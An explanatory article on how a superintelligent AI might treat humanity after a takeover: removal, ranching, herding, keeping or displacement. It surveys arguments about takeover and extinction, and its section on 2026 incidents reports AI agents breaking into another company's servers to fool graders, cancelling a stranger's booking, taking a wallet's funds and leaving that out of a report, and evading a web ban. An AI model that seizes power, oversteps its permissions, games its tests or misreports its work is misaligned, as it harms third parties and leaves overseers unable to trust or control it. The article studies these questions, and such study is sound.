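# How advanced AI might relate to humanity in the long run: takeover, ranching, herding, keeping and displacement

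## The possible relationships and what tells them apart

Much of the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) covers whether AI systems might seize power, but not what would happen to people in the decades and centuries after AI outgrew human control. The philosopher Adam Bales noted in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that the consequences for humans have had comparatively little attention. Some writers expect extinction, some expect machines to rule people or look after them, and others expect people to end up with no work to do and no say in decisions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, examined the dispute over whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor, and counted 20 chains of argument on the optimistic side and 16 on the pessimistic side.

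A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than any human at nearly all mental work. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals depart from what its developers, or humanity at large, intended. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of such systems, separates the control problem (whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves) from the alignment problem (whether its goals would stay consistent with human values). An AI that nobody can switch off might still treat people well if its goals are good, and if people can switch off a misaligned AI, they can repair it. Much of the difference between the outcomes below comes from how far control and alignment each fail.

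A *takeover* happens when AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes, rather than being given it or buying it. *Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without a takeover. Bales distinguishes three forms: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), take away people's capacity to build a decent daily life (incapacitation), or leave humanity as a species without influence over the course of civilisation (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement is the closest to disempowerment as defined here, and it could happen even if people had enough food and good friends.

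*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases with no realistic way back, so handing decisions to machines does not qualify while people can still reverse this. The paper also treats extinction as a claim that needs its own argument, because people live across the planet in very different conditions and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

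Nobody has built a superintelligence, but the question of how one might relate to humanity is no longer remote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that several developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, now address loss of control in their safety policies.

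### Two premises about goals

Most arguments about what a superintelligence would do rely on two premises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can apply that skill to curing disease or to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and becoming a better planner does not by itself change its goal. A common objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that harming people is wrong. Bostrom replies that the thesis holds even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a system could plan superbly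 and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis concerns what is possible, so it gives no probability that any actual AI will end up with goals people dislike. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both as theoretical constructions and as physical machines. Forecasting an AI's goals also requires knowing which goals developers will manage to instil. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a machine that valued only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That judgement predates today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Bales lists it as an open possibility that such models make good goals easier to supply.

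The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a very wide range of final goals gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown, prevent changes to its goals and acquire resources, whether or not it values survival or wealth for their own sake. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists then and still has the goal. Better technology and more matter and energy also help. Even a modest goal can have this effect. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it has made 32, so long as it has nothing better to do with them.

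Bostrom attached conditions to this. An agent that can't easily gather and use resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and an agent among rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that he thought nobody yet fully understood. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention, and Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Leading researchers disagree about the danger. Bales notes that Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take the threat seriously.

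Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gets from these premises to disempowerment by arguing that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so an AI with such goals will try to do it. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle what the AI does with people afterwards. It might be indifferent to them, which some writers argue would lead to extinction, or it might need them, or it might like having them around. Bostrom warns that an AI that treats people well because doing so currently serves its goal would stop as soon as it expected to do better by harming them. This warning applies to any arrangement in which humans are safe because they are useful.

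### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described twelve possible outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk, summarizes each in a line or two. Some involve cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, and uploads, which are human minds running as software. The table groups the twelve by who holds power and whether humans survive.

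| Who holds power | Do humans survive? | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | Yes | **Benevolent Dictator:** an AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. **Protector God:** a hidden AI promotes human happiness while people keep the feeling of control. **Gatekeeper:** an AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. **Zookeeper:** an AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate. |
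| AI systems | No | **Conquerors:** AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. **Descendants:** AIs replace humans so gracefully that people see them as worthy heirs. |
| Humans, over a superintelligence | Yes | **Enslaved God:** humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology and wealth it produces. |
| Many parties | Yes | **Libertarian Utopia:** humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights. **Egalitarian Utopia:** humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist with no private property and a guaranteed income. |
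| Humans, with no superintelligence | Yes | **1984:** a surveillance state bans the research. **Reversion:** society goes back to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. |
| Nobody | No | **Self-destruction:** humanity drives itself extinct by other means first. |

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, used the list to ask readers which of these societies they would prefer. He published the answers of the first 14,866 respondents and urged readers to ask what they want to happen before asking what will happen. A set of end states is enough for that purpose, but a forecast must also cover how each state would arise and whether it would last, which the list does not.

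The book covers the routes to these outcomes separately, in the previous chapter. According to sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, a reader's notes on the book, it also says that a hierarchy is stable only while no party, at any level, would gain by changing its behaviour. A government that gives its citizens too little in return for their obedience, for example, may be overthrown. Several of the twelve scenarios look unstable by this test. Libertarian Utopia requires superintelligences to keep respecting the property of people who could not stop them taking it, and Enslaved God requires humans to keep confining something that can out-think them. Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper are more stable, whether or not they would be good to live in, because the stronger party wants the arrangement.

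The twelve also include no case in which an AI holds people for what they produce, or in which people lose their place through ordinary economic competition. A longer catalogue, Globaia's *How It Could Go*, plots 26 scenarios and eight routes to takeover by how much control humans keep and how well they live. Most of its scenarios involve surrendering control. But a position on that chart does not explain why an AI would bring about one outcome rather than a nearby one.

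### Four questions and five relationships

Four questions about motive and mechanism do more of that explaining.

*Does the AI want humans for themselves?* Here, an AI "wants" whatever its goals favour, whether or not it has feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an AI can behave dangerously without being conscious or hostile. An AI that values people as an end has a reason to maintain them even when they are of no use to it.

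*Are humans useful to the AI?* Something has *instrumental value* if it is worth having as a means to another goal. Human labour might have such value to an AI until a more efficient substitute becomes available.

*Can humans leave or resist?* People who can leave or resist can bargain over how others treat them. People who can do neither live under what republican political theory calls *domination*, which means that another party can interfere with them at will, even if it never does.

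*Does anyone direct the outcome?* Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. There may also be nobody in charge who could stop an unwanted outcome.

Different answers to these questions pick out five relationships.

In *removal*, AI systems kill humans, or humans die out, because humans are in the way, a threat, or worth less than what could replace them. Tegmark, quoted by sive.rs, compares this to engineers who may have nothing against ants but are about to flood a valley with an anthill in it for a hydroelectric scheme.

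*Ranching* means holding a population for what it yields while controlling its living conditions and numbers. A dairy farmer, for example, decides what the cows eat, where they sleep, whether they breed and when they die.

*Herding* means using a population's surroundings, incentives and information to steer where it goes, while it otherwise looks after itself. Sheep on open hill pasture find their own grass, but the shepherd and dog decide which hill they graze on.

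*Keeping* means maintaining humans because the AI values their existence or welfare. The everyday case is a pet dog that does no work.

*Displacement* means humans losing income and influence because AI does their work better and more cheaply, even if nobody intends it. Cars displaced working horses in a similar way. In another passage quoted on sive.rs, Tegmark imagines a horse in 1900 looking at an automobile and trusting that horses will find new jobs because they always had before. When humans lose influence as well as income, writers often call the process gradual disempowerment.

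| | Does the AI want humans for themselves? | Are humans useful to it? | Can humans leave or resist? | Does anyone direct the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | No, or too little to matter | No, or less than a replacement | Not well enough to prevent it | Often, though the deaths may be a side effect |
| **Ranching** | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Herding** | Possibly | Often | In principle, though steering makes it less likely | Yes |
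| **Keeping** | Yes | Not necessarily | Usually not | Yes |
| **Displacement** | Makes little difference to the process | Less and less | On paper, with shrinking bargaining power | Not necessarily |

Some of these boundaries depend on motives, so an onlooker may not be able to see them. A farmer can be fond of a cow, and a family can rely on its dog to bark at burglars. The difference between ranching and keeping shows when the animal is no longer useful, because only a keeper goes on caring for it. Relationships can also overlap. The AI in Protector God is a keeper because it cares about human happiness, but it also herds people through hidden nudges.

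Writers use the animal words loosely. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark about machines keeping people as pets has served as both a joke and a forecast. Jerry Kaplan, who wrote *Humans Need Not Apply*, has combined farming humans and holding them on a reserve in a single scenario, although only a farm depends on what its animals yield. From here on, each of the five words has only the meaning given above.

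One relationship can follow another. An AI that still depends on people to run power stations and chip factories has a reason to keep those people alive and working. Once machines can do the work, that reason is gone, and the AI may then keep or remove humans depending on whether it wants them for their own sake. Different people may also meet different fates at the same time. The AI in Zookeeper, for example, keeps only some of them.

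Humans might also stay in control permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Only adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Human control would then mean control by one government or company, and most people might have no more say than they would under an AI.

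## Why a takeover might end in removal, and why it might not

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a short argument for expecting removal in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life and could serve its goals better with more resources, and he concludes that everyone would die. He does not try to prove in the post that an AI would be indifferent.

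### Energy, rivals and replacements

People live on energy and matter that an AI could put to other uses. Soares recalled, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of the Earth would release about ten times the energy that area gets from a day's sunlight. An AI could use that energy to design technology faster or launch spacecraft sooner, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

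Soares argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because there is vastly more energy elsewhere. It could mine the asteroids and still take the biosphere, and it would do both provided that it got more energy out of the biosphere than it used to collect it. It could also kill everyone indirectly by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a structure known as a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth.

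Heavy industry might make the Earth uninhabitable well before that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied under the post, thought it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. Soares later used a similar ending in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI in the book's story either kills people directly or expands its factories until their waste heat boils the oceans.

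Humans might also be a threat. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be able to fight the first even if people could not. The AI could try to watch everybody and stop any such project, but Soares thinks killing people would be easier than running surveillance that clever humans keep trying to evade. A commenter under the post suggested that the AI could instead destroy humanity's technology, since eight billion people without it could not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter conceded that this might be just as bad for most of those people, because they depend on global supply chains.

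That leaves the hope that humans would be worth more to the AI alive, because they could work for it or trade with it. Soares replies that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into a better trading partner, or into a drone that does the work without asking for payment. The 2025 book also holds that humans are unlikely to be especially useful to such an AI, according to a review of it, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

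### Cows and horses

People often object that humans are far more capable than cows and have not killed all the cows. Soares's answer is that humans don't yet know how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and he thinks that cow numbers might collapse if they succeed. Something like this has already happened to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. (Economists draw on the same history in arguments about wages, which don't depend on anybody dying.)

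Soares says there are still plenty of horses because some people like them. He accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would let them live, as long as it liked them better than anything else it could make from the same matter.

The comparison leaves out what it costs to keep a horse. Pasture, feed and care are a real expense for most owners, so few people keep a horse they neither need nor like. An AI with the resources of a solar system might need a far smaller share of them to keep humans, and Christiano based his reply on that possibility.

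### The price of sparing humanity

Christiano agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but he put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He complained that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain from killing people. He guessed that the killing would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

Most of this loss comes from delay. To keep the Earth habitable, an AI would have to build up its industry more slowly, which Christiano guessed would delay it by more like a month than a year. Galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, so a month's delay would lose the AI only a tiny share of the resources it could otherwise reach. Burning the biosphere would gain it even less, since by Soares's own figure this would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and only once.

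The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. A trillionth of that is $100 a year for the whole of humanity, which is Christiano's illustration, and a billionth is $100,000. For one person who earns $50,000 a year, a billionth is a two-hundredth of a cent. Christiano thinks that most human societies would willingly spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on minor aims, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

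If sparing people takes this little, a very weak preference is enough to decide the outcome. An AI might spare people if it cared a billionth as much about human survival as about everything else, but it might not if it had an equally weak wish to be rid of them. Christiano thinks the real dispute is over which preference an AI would have.

Another commenter made a similar argument about the threat from a rival AI. An AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person and have them also run the human habitat and its machinery. This would not take much energy compared with what people's own bodies use. The guards would be more copies of AI systems and robots that the society already had everywhere. Killing people may still be easier than guarding them, as Soares claims, but it would save too little to sway an AI with even a slight reason to keep people alive.

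The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources would preserve little else. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while keeping people only as software might take nearer a trillionth. An AI with a very weak preference for sparing people might therefore keep them only as software.

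### Would an AI care even slightly?

AI systems may come to care a little about humanity by accident. Christiano thinks that minds tend to have messy preferences, and that there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a bit about the civilization that created it and dealt with it. He knew of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

The AI might also spare people because someone else could reward it for doing so. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens who cared what had happened to its makers. Some writers also suggest *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, people simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict with humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it would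 have a reason to treat people kindly if that took few resources.

Soares finds the acausal arguments confused, although he thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He is more concerned with what the AI itself would want. He thinks that making an AI care slightly about humans, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Developers would have to direct a weak desire at the right object as precisely as a strong one.

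Soares also considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly human. But the AI might then build an altered version of humanity that suited it better, which Soares counts as killing us. He compares this to people deciding to preserve the natural environment but changing it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering.

The 2025 book illustrates the point with an imaginary chatbot called Mink, trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, as Astral Codex Ten summarizes it, a superintelligent Mink puts humans in cages and makes them chat with constant delight. If its goals come out slightly differently, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds them. In another version, it finds strings of nonsense more satisfying than conversation. An AI trained to engage people could therefore end up with no use for them.

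Language models have complicated this dispute. A commenter asked Soares why these models, which seem to care about people, were not evidence against his view. He answered that a model can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. If it did care, he would expect it to care about things that usually accompany human welfare, and a far more powerful AI could pursue those things in ways that no longer benefit people. The commenter replied that developers now train models to favour certain kinds of answer, and that this training is less likely to fail when the model already understands human values.

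The Argument's reviewer, who has debated Yudkowsky for years, was unsure both before and after reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI's goals so that it would not kill people. The reviewer also objects that the book barely argues for its premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. Soares's argument from resources depends on this premise too, because an AI whose only goal was to answer the current question would have no use for extra galaxies.

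### When slight caring is not enough

An AI might care a little about people and still let them die. Greenblatt describes several ways in which this could happen.

The AI might be impatient. If it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month, sparing people would no longer be a small sacrifice. Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. Much of what an impatient AI hoped to gain would have lost its value by the time it won, so it would have more reason to accept a deal with humans instead.

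Competition between AIs could make sparing people a much greater sacrifice. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industrial capacity every month, and one spends a month protecting people instead. It ends the month half the size of its rival. Together, the two AIs lose almost nothing in the long run from the delay, but the one that protected people might lose its share of everything. They could agree to spare people and share the burden, so the danger arises when they cannot make or enforce such an agreement. In 2023, Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

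Soares thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he expects no drawn-out fights over resources, which are the cause of death that worries Christiano most. The 2025 book also describes one AI pulling ahead of everything else. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer objects that the story relies on an invented technique to make a single AI suddenly dangerous, and expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over years instead. That would give people more warning, but more AIs would be racing one another.

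A very powerful AI could contain humanity with a negligible share of its resources, but a weak one may be unable to spare people without putting itself at risk. An AI that could only just win might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also kill people because it sees no other way to be sure they won't fight back. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many people as well. But an AI that is not yet secure may want human allies, which gives it a temporary reason to spare people.

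An AI might also want something that people cannot survive. Christiano's examples include an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre and an AI that just doesn't like humans very much. He judged complete indifference, the case Soares analysed, less likely to destroy humanity than unusual preferences like these, wars between AIs, or killings by weak AIs.

Finally, the AI might never get round to saving anyone. People and organizations are bad at acting on minor priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a superintelligence would have the same failing.

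### Greenblatt's estimates

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt expects about 50% of the people now living to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. The 50% is an average over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to everyone's death. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent. By extinction he means that the takeover leaves no human alive within 300 years.

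He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction, or overall | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth unlivable | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people die on average | 15% |
| AIs kill people to win or keep power | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
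| AIs actively want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

Greenblatt explains his estimate for industrial expansion in the most detail. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He allows a 20% chance that impatience, a race or some other failure makes a small motive useless. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He raises this slightly because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AIs care about, and because the AIs might not want to expand fast. That leaves the 25% in the table.

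The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that around 35% of people die from all causes, which adds another 26 percentage points, for a total of about 50%.

Greenblatt makes clear that all the inputs are guesses. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and he ran out of time to defend his 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little. A commenter who found the reasoning sound could not put that chance above 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the first step lowers the chance that small motives save people from industrial expansion from 68% to 12%. Such rough estimates also change easily. A commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

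Greenblatt doubts that the exact figure matters much, since humans would lose control of the future either way. Soares likewise cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe than about whether a few people survive on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. Another participant in the discussion objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. For those people, the difference between a 25% and a 95% chance of extinction is important, although they might not live well if spared.

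### What the 2026 incidents show about AI goals

The AIs in these arguments are hypothetical, but in 2026 real AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, which evaluates AI systems, examines the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tests, some of which were impossible to pass by the permitted route. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

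Most of the agents apparently hoped to learn how an automated program would mark their work, so that they could fool it. The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in the marking program, and 66 wanted infrastructure or login credentials that might be useful more generally. AI tools did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely, so the exact counts may be wrong.

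The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have something that would help them pass a test, which did not require any hostility towards it. This resembles the instrumental convergence described earlier, since even a goal this narrow led them to go after access and resources that belonged to somebody else. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a smaller case. A software developer in Melbourne was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent had already done so by cancelling the booking of the person in first place.

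Many of the agents in the July attack recognized that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. Soares could point out that the agents' concern for outsiders, if they had any, was mostly too weak to protect those outsiders. However, these agents expected to fail their tests if they held back, whereas Christiano's argument is about an AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources.

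A better comparison would be a case in which an AI had nothing to lose by showing restraint. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report on OpenAI's disclosures, describes something close to this. An agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web kept developing a way around the ban after it had found another way to answer its question, and even after the task was over. This was one agent breaking a rule, with no lives at stake, but it suggests that an AI will not always show restraint, even when it has little to lose by doing so.

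According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest, and 21 of the 100 agents gave helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining the attack. But the agents they helped were other AIs, and OpenAI may have taught them to do this. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

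An AI that thinks about harm may also reach its own conclusions about what is harmful. In June, an OpenAI agent needed some test currency, which has no monetary value, and took it from a wallet that did not belong to it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the agent considered whether this was ethical and decided that the funds were effectively abandoned. It then left the source of the funds out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgment about harm for the owner's permission. An AI that created Soares's altered likeness of humanity would be making a similar substitution, and nobody could overrule it.

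These cases don't show that AI agents generally want power. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs, ITWeb reports. OpenAI described its models' actions in the July attack as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, the question that matters most for predicting removal.

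They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Yoshua Bengio, whom Financiarul quotes, suspects that earlier marking programs had failed to notice successful cheating and so rewarded it. If he is right, better marking might prevent some of this behaviour. But attempts to correct a model can have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. The company thought the cause might be training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

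## Ruling humans for what they produce

An AI that cares nothing for people might still leave them alive if it can take part of what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson made the same argument about human rulers. A bandit who robs a village and moves on has no reason to leave anything behind, but one who settles there and robs the same people every year does better if he takes only part of the harvest, because they then have seed to plant and a reason to plant it. Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle and sees that they have water. Such a ruler has an *encompassing interest*, a stake in his subjects' prosperity that comes from taking a share of their output.

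Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) applies this reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which takes zinc, and humans own the zinc. Thompson asks when the AI would stop short of taking everything, using four cases in which the humans' position gets progressively weaker.

### Thompson's four cases

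| What humans can do | The AI's payoffs, from best to worst | When the AI holds back | Result for humans if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Steal without punishment; trade; steal and suffer punishment | Punishing costs humans less than putting up with the theft | They sell their zinc at the market price |
| Flee to a rival AI | Take everything; skim off a part; take what remains after people flee; trade | It is patient enough | They lose a part in every period |
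| Nothing, because one AI has trapped them | Take everything; tax a part; take what discouraged people still make; trade | It is patient enough | They lose a part in every period and cannot leave |
| Withhold future output from an AI that has no long-term stake in them | Steal a large surplus; trade; ignore humans; steal from people who make only enough for themselves | It is patient enough to pay now for zinc that arrives later | They sell their zinc on credit |

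When humans can punish theft, they might fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI takes the threat seriously only if people would carry it out, which they will do if the punishment harms them less than the theft. Thompson expects some thefts to go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because catching every criminal would be too expensive. This case describes the world before a takeover, because the AI is strong enough to steal but too weak to escape the consequences.

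In the next case, no human government can punish the AI, but other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never come back. The local AI may therefore prefer to *skim*, taking little enough that people stay.

Its choice depends on its patience, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. This is the value today of one unit of zinc that arrives in the next period, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, s what it gets in each later period after people have fled, and T what it gets in each period by skimming. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

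δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The AI skims if its immediate gain from theft is no larger than the discounted value of what it would lose in later periods. Suppose theft brings in 10 units of zinc at first and 2 in each later period, while skimming brings in 6 every period. The AI then skims if δ is at least 0.5, meaning that it values the next period's zinc at least half as much as today's.

People gain from fleeing only if the rival takes less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it needs little zinc or is more benevolent. People must also be able to leave, but an AI that can take their property at will could probably stop them, as farmers stop livestock with fences.

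If one AI dominates or several collude, people cannot leave and have no choices left to make. The same formula applies, but s now stands for what people still produce after they have lost everything and have little reason to work. A patient AI taxes them, taking part of what they produce and giving nothing in return. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from backups, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

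A long life helps only if the AI expects to stay in power. According to *Stationary bandit theory*, an encyclopaedia article on Olson's idea, a settled ruler who is unsure of his hold on power may go back to taking as much as he can at once. Rival AIs give people somewhere to flee, but they also make each AI less sure that it will still be there to collect what people produce next year.

In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take from people, for example because many AIs have a weak hold on the same humans. He adapts an economic model of banditry in precolonial Africa. People make only enough zinc for their own use, so robbing them isn't worth the energy and attention. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. It will pay in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E, where I is what it gains by ignoring people and E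 is what it gains from trade. If I is 4 and E is 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. People don't need to organize a strike, because anyone who made a surplus would lose it.

Thompson describes people as worse off in this last case than under an AI that taxes them for ever. But under his own payoffs, people who sell on credit get the full benefit of trade, which a taxed population never does.

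The argument about credit also rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the AI can rob people but cannot make them work, although slave owners did both. The other is that the AI would do worse by stealing from people who make only enough for themselves than by trading with them. When people are trapped, however, Thompson ranks taking what discouraged people still make above trading with them. Both rankings could be right if people who make only enough for themselves have almost nothing to take. But if the AI still preferred taking what little they have, it would steal rather than trade.

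Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. His conclusion covers theft but not displacement, because the AI in his model cannot remove people and put something more productive in their place. It can only trade with them, steal or skim from them, tax them or ignore them.

### When replacing people pays better

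An example with invented numbers shows how much that missing option matters. Suppose humans would produce 100 units a year if they kept everything, and they work less as the AI takes more. When the AI takes a share t, they produce 100(1 − t), so it collects 100t(1 − t). If it takes nine tenths, people produce only 10 units and it collects 9. It collects the most by taking half, in which case people produce 50 units and the AI and the humans get 25 each.

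Suppose the AI could instead seize the humans' stock of goods and equipment, worth 200, after which they would produce nothing more. An income of 25 a year forever, starting in a year, is worth 25/r today, where r is the AI's discount rate (a low rate means a patient AI). At 10% the income is worth 250, so the AI leaves people working. At 15% it is worth about 167, so the AI seizes the stock. The two choices are equal at 12.5%. So far, the example is consistent with Thompson's claim that patience protects people.

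Now suppose that machines on the same land would yield 40 a year after costs. If the AI removes the humans, it gets 200 immediately and then an income worth 40/r, compared with 25/r if it keeps them. Removal is worth more at every discount rate, even if there is nothing to seize.

Humans could be worth more to the AI than these machines if it limited what it took from them. Thompson points out that rulers sometimes gain by accepting a fixed tax schedule, due process or a cap on their share, because people who trust such limits produce more. If the AI took a flat 60 a year and let people keep the rest, they would produce the full 100 and have 40 left. At any discount rate below 10%, the AI would gain more from this than from removing them. But this would work only if people trusted a promise that nobody could enforce, and machines that yielded 100 a year would be worth more to the AI than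 anything humans could give it.

Once machines can replace people, an AI's patience can work against people. Suppose the machines cost 500 to build and yield 40 a year. The stock the AI seizes covers 200 of the cost, so it spends another 300 to gain 15 a year more than ranching would yield, which is worthwhile only if its discount rate is below 5%. In this version, an impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one (between 5% and 12.5%) ranches them, and a very patient one replaces them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient.

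Ranching therefore lasts only while using humans remains the AI's best way to get something it wants. Thompson addresses this in a footnote with the principle of comparative advantage, which economists also apply to wages. He argues that even if an AI could make zinc better than people can, it would leave the zinc to humans because its computing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering or the design of tiny machines. This assumes that the AI can't build simpler machines to make zinc without using many resources. It also leaves out the resources that humans use up, such as the land in the example, which might yield more without them.

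### What humans could offer

People who think a superintelligence would have no use for humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argued that ants could do a great deal for us, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, driving other insects off crops, looking for leaks inside walls, or leaving our kitchens when asked. People can't get most of this by force, because killing an ant yields only its dirt and a few crumbs.

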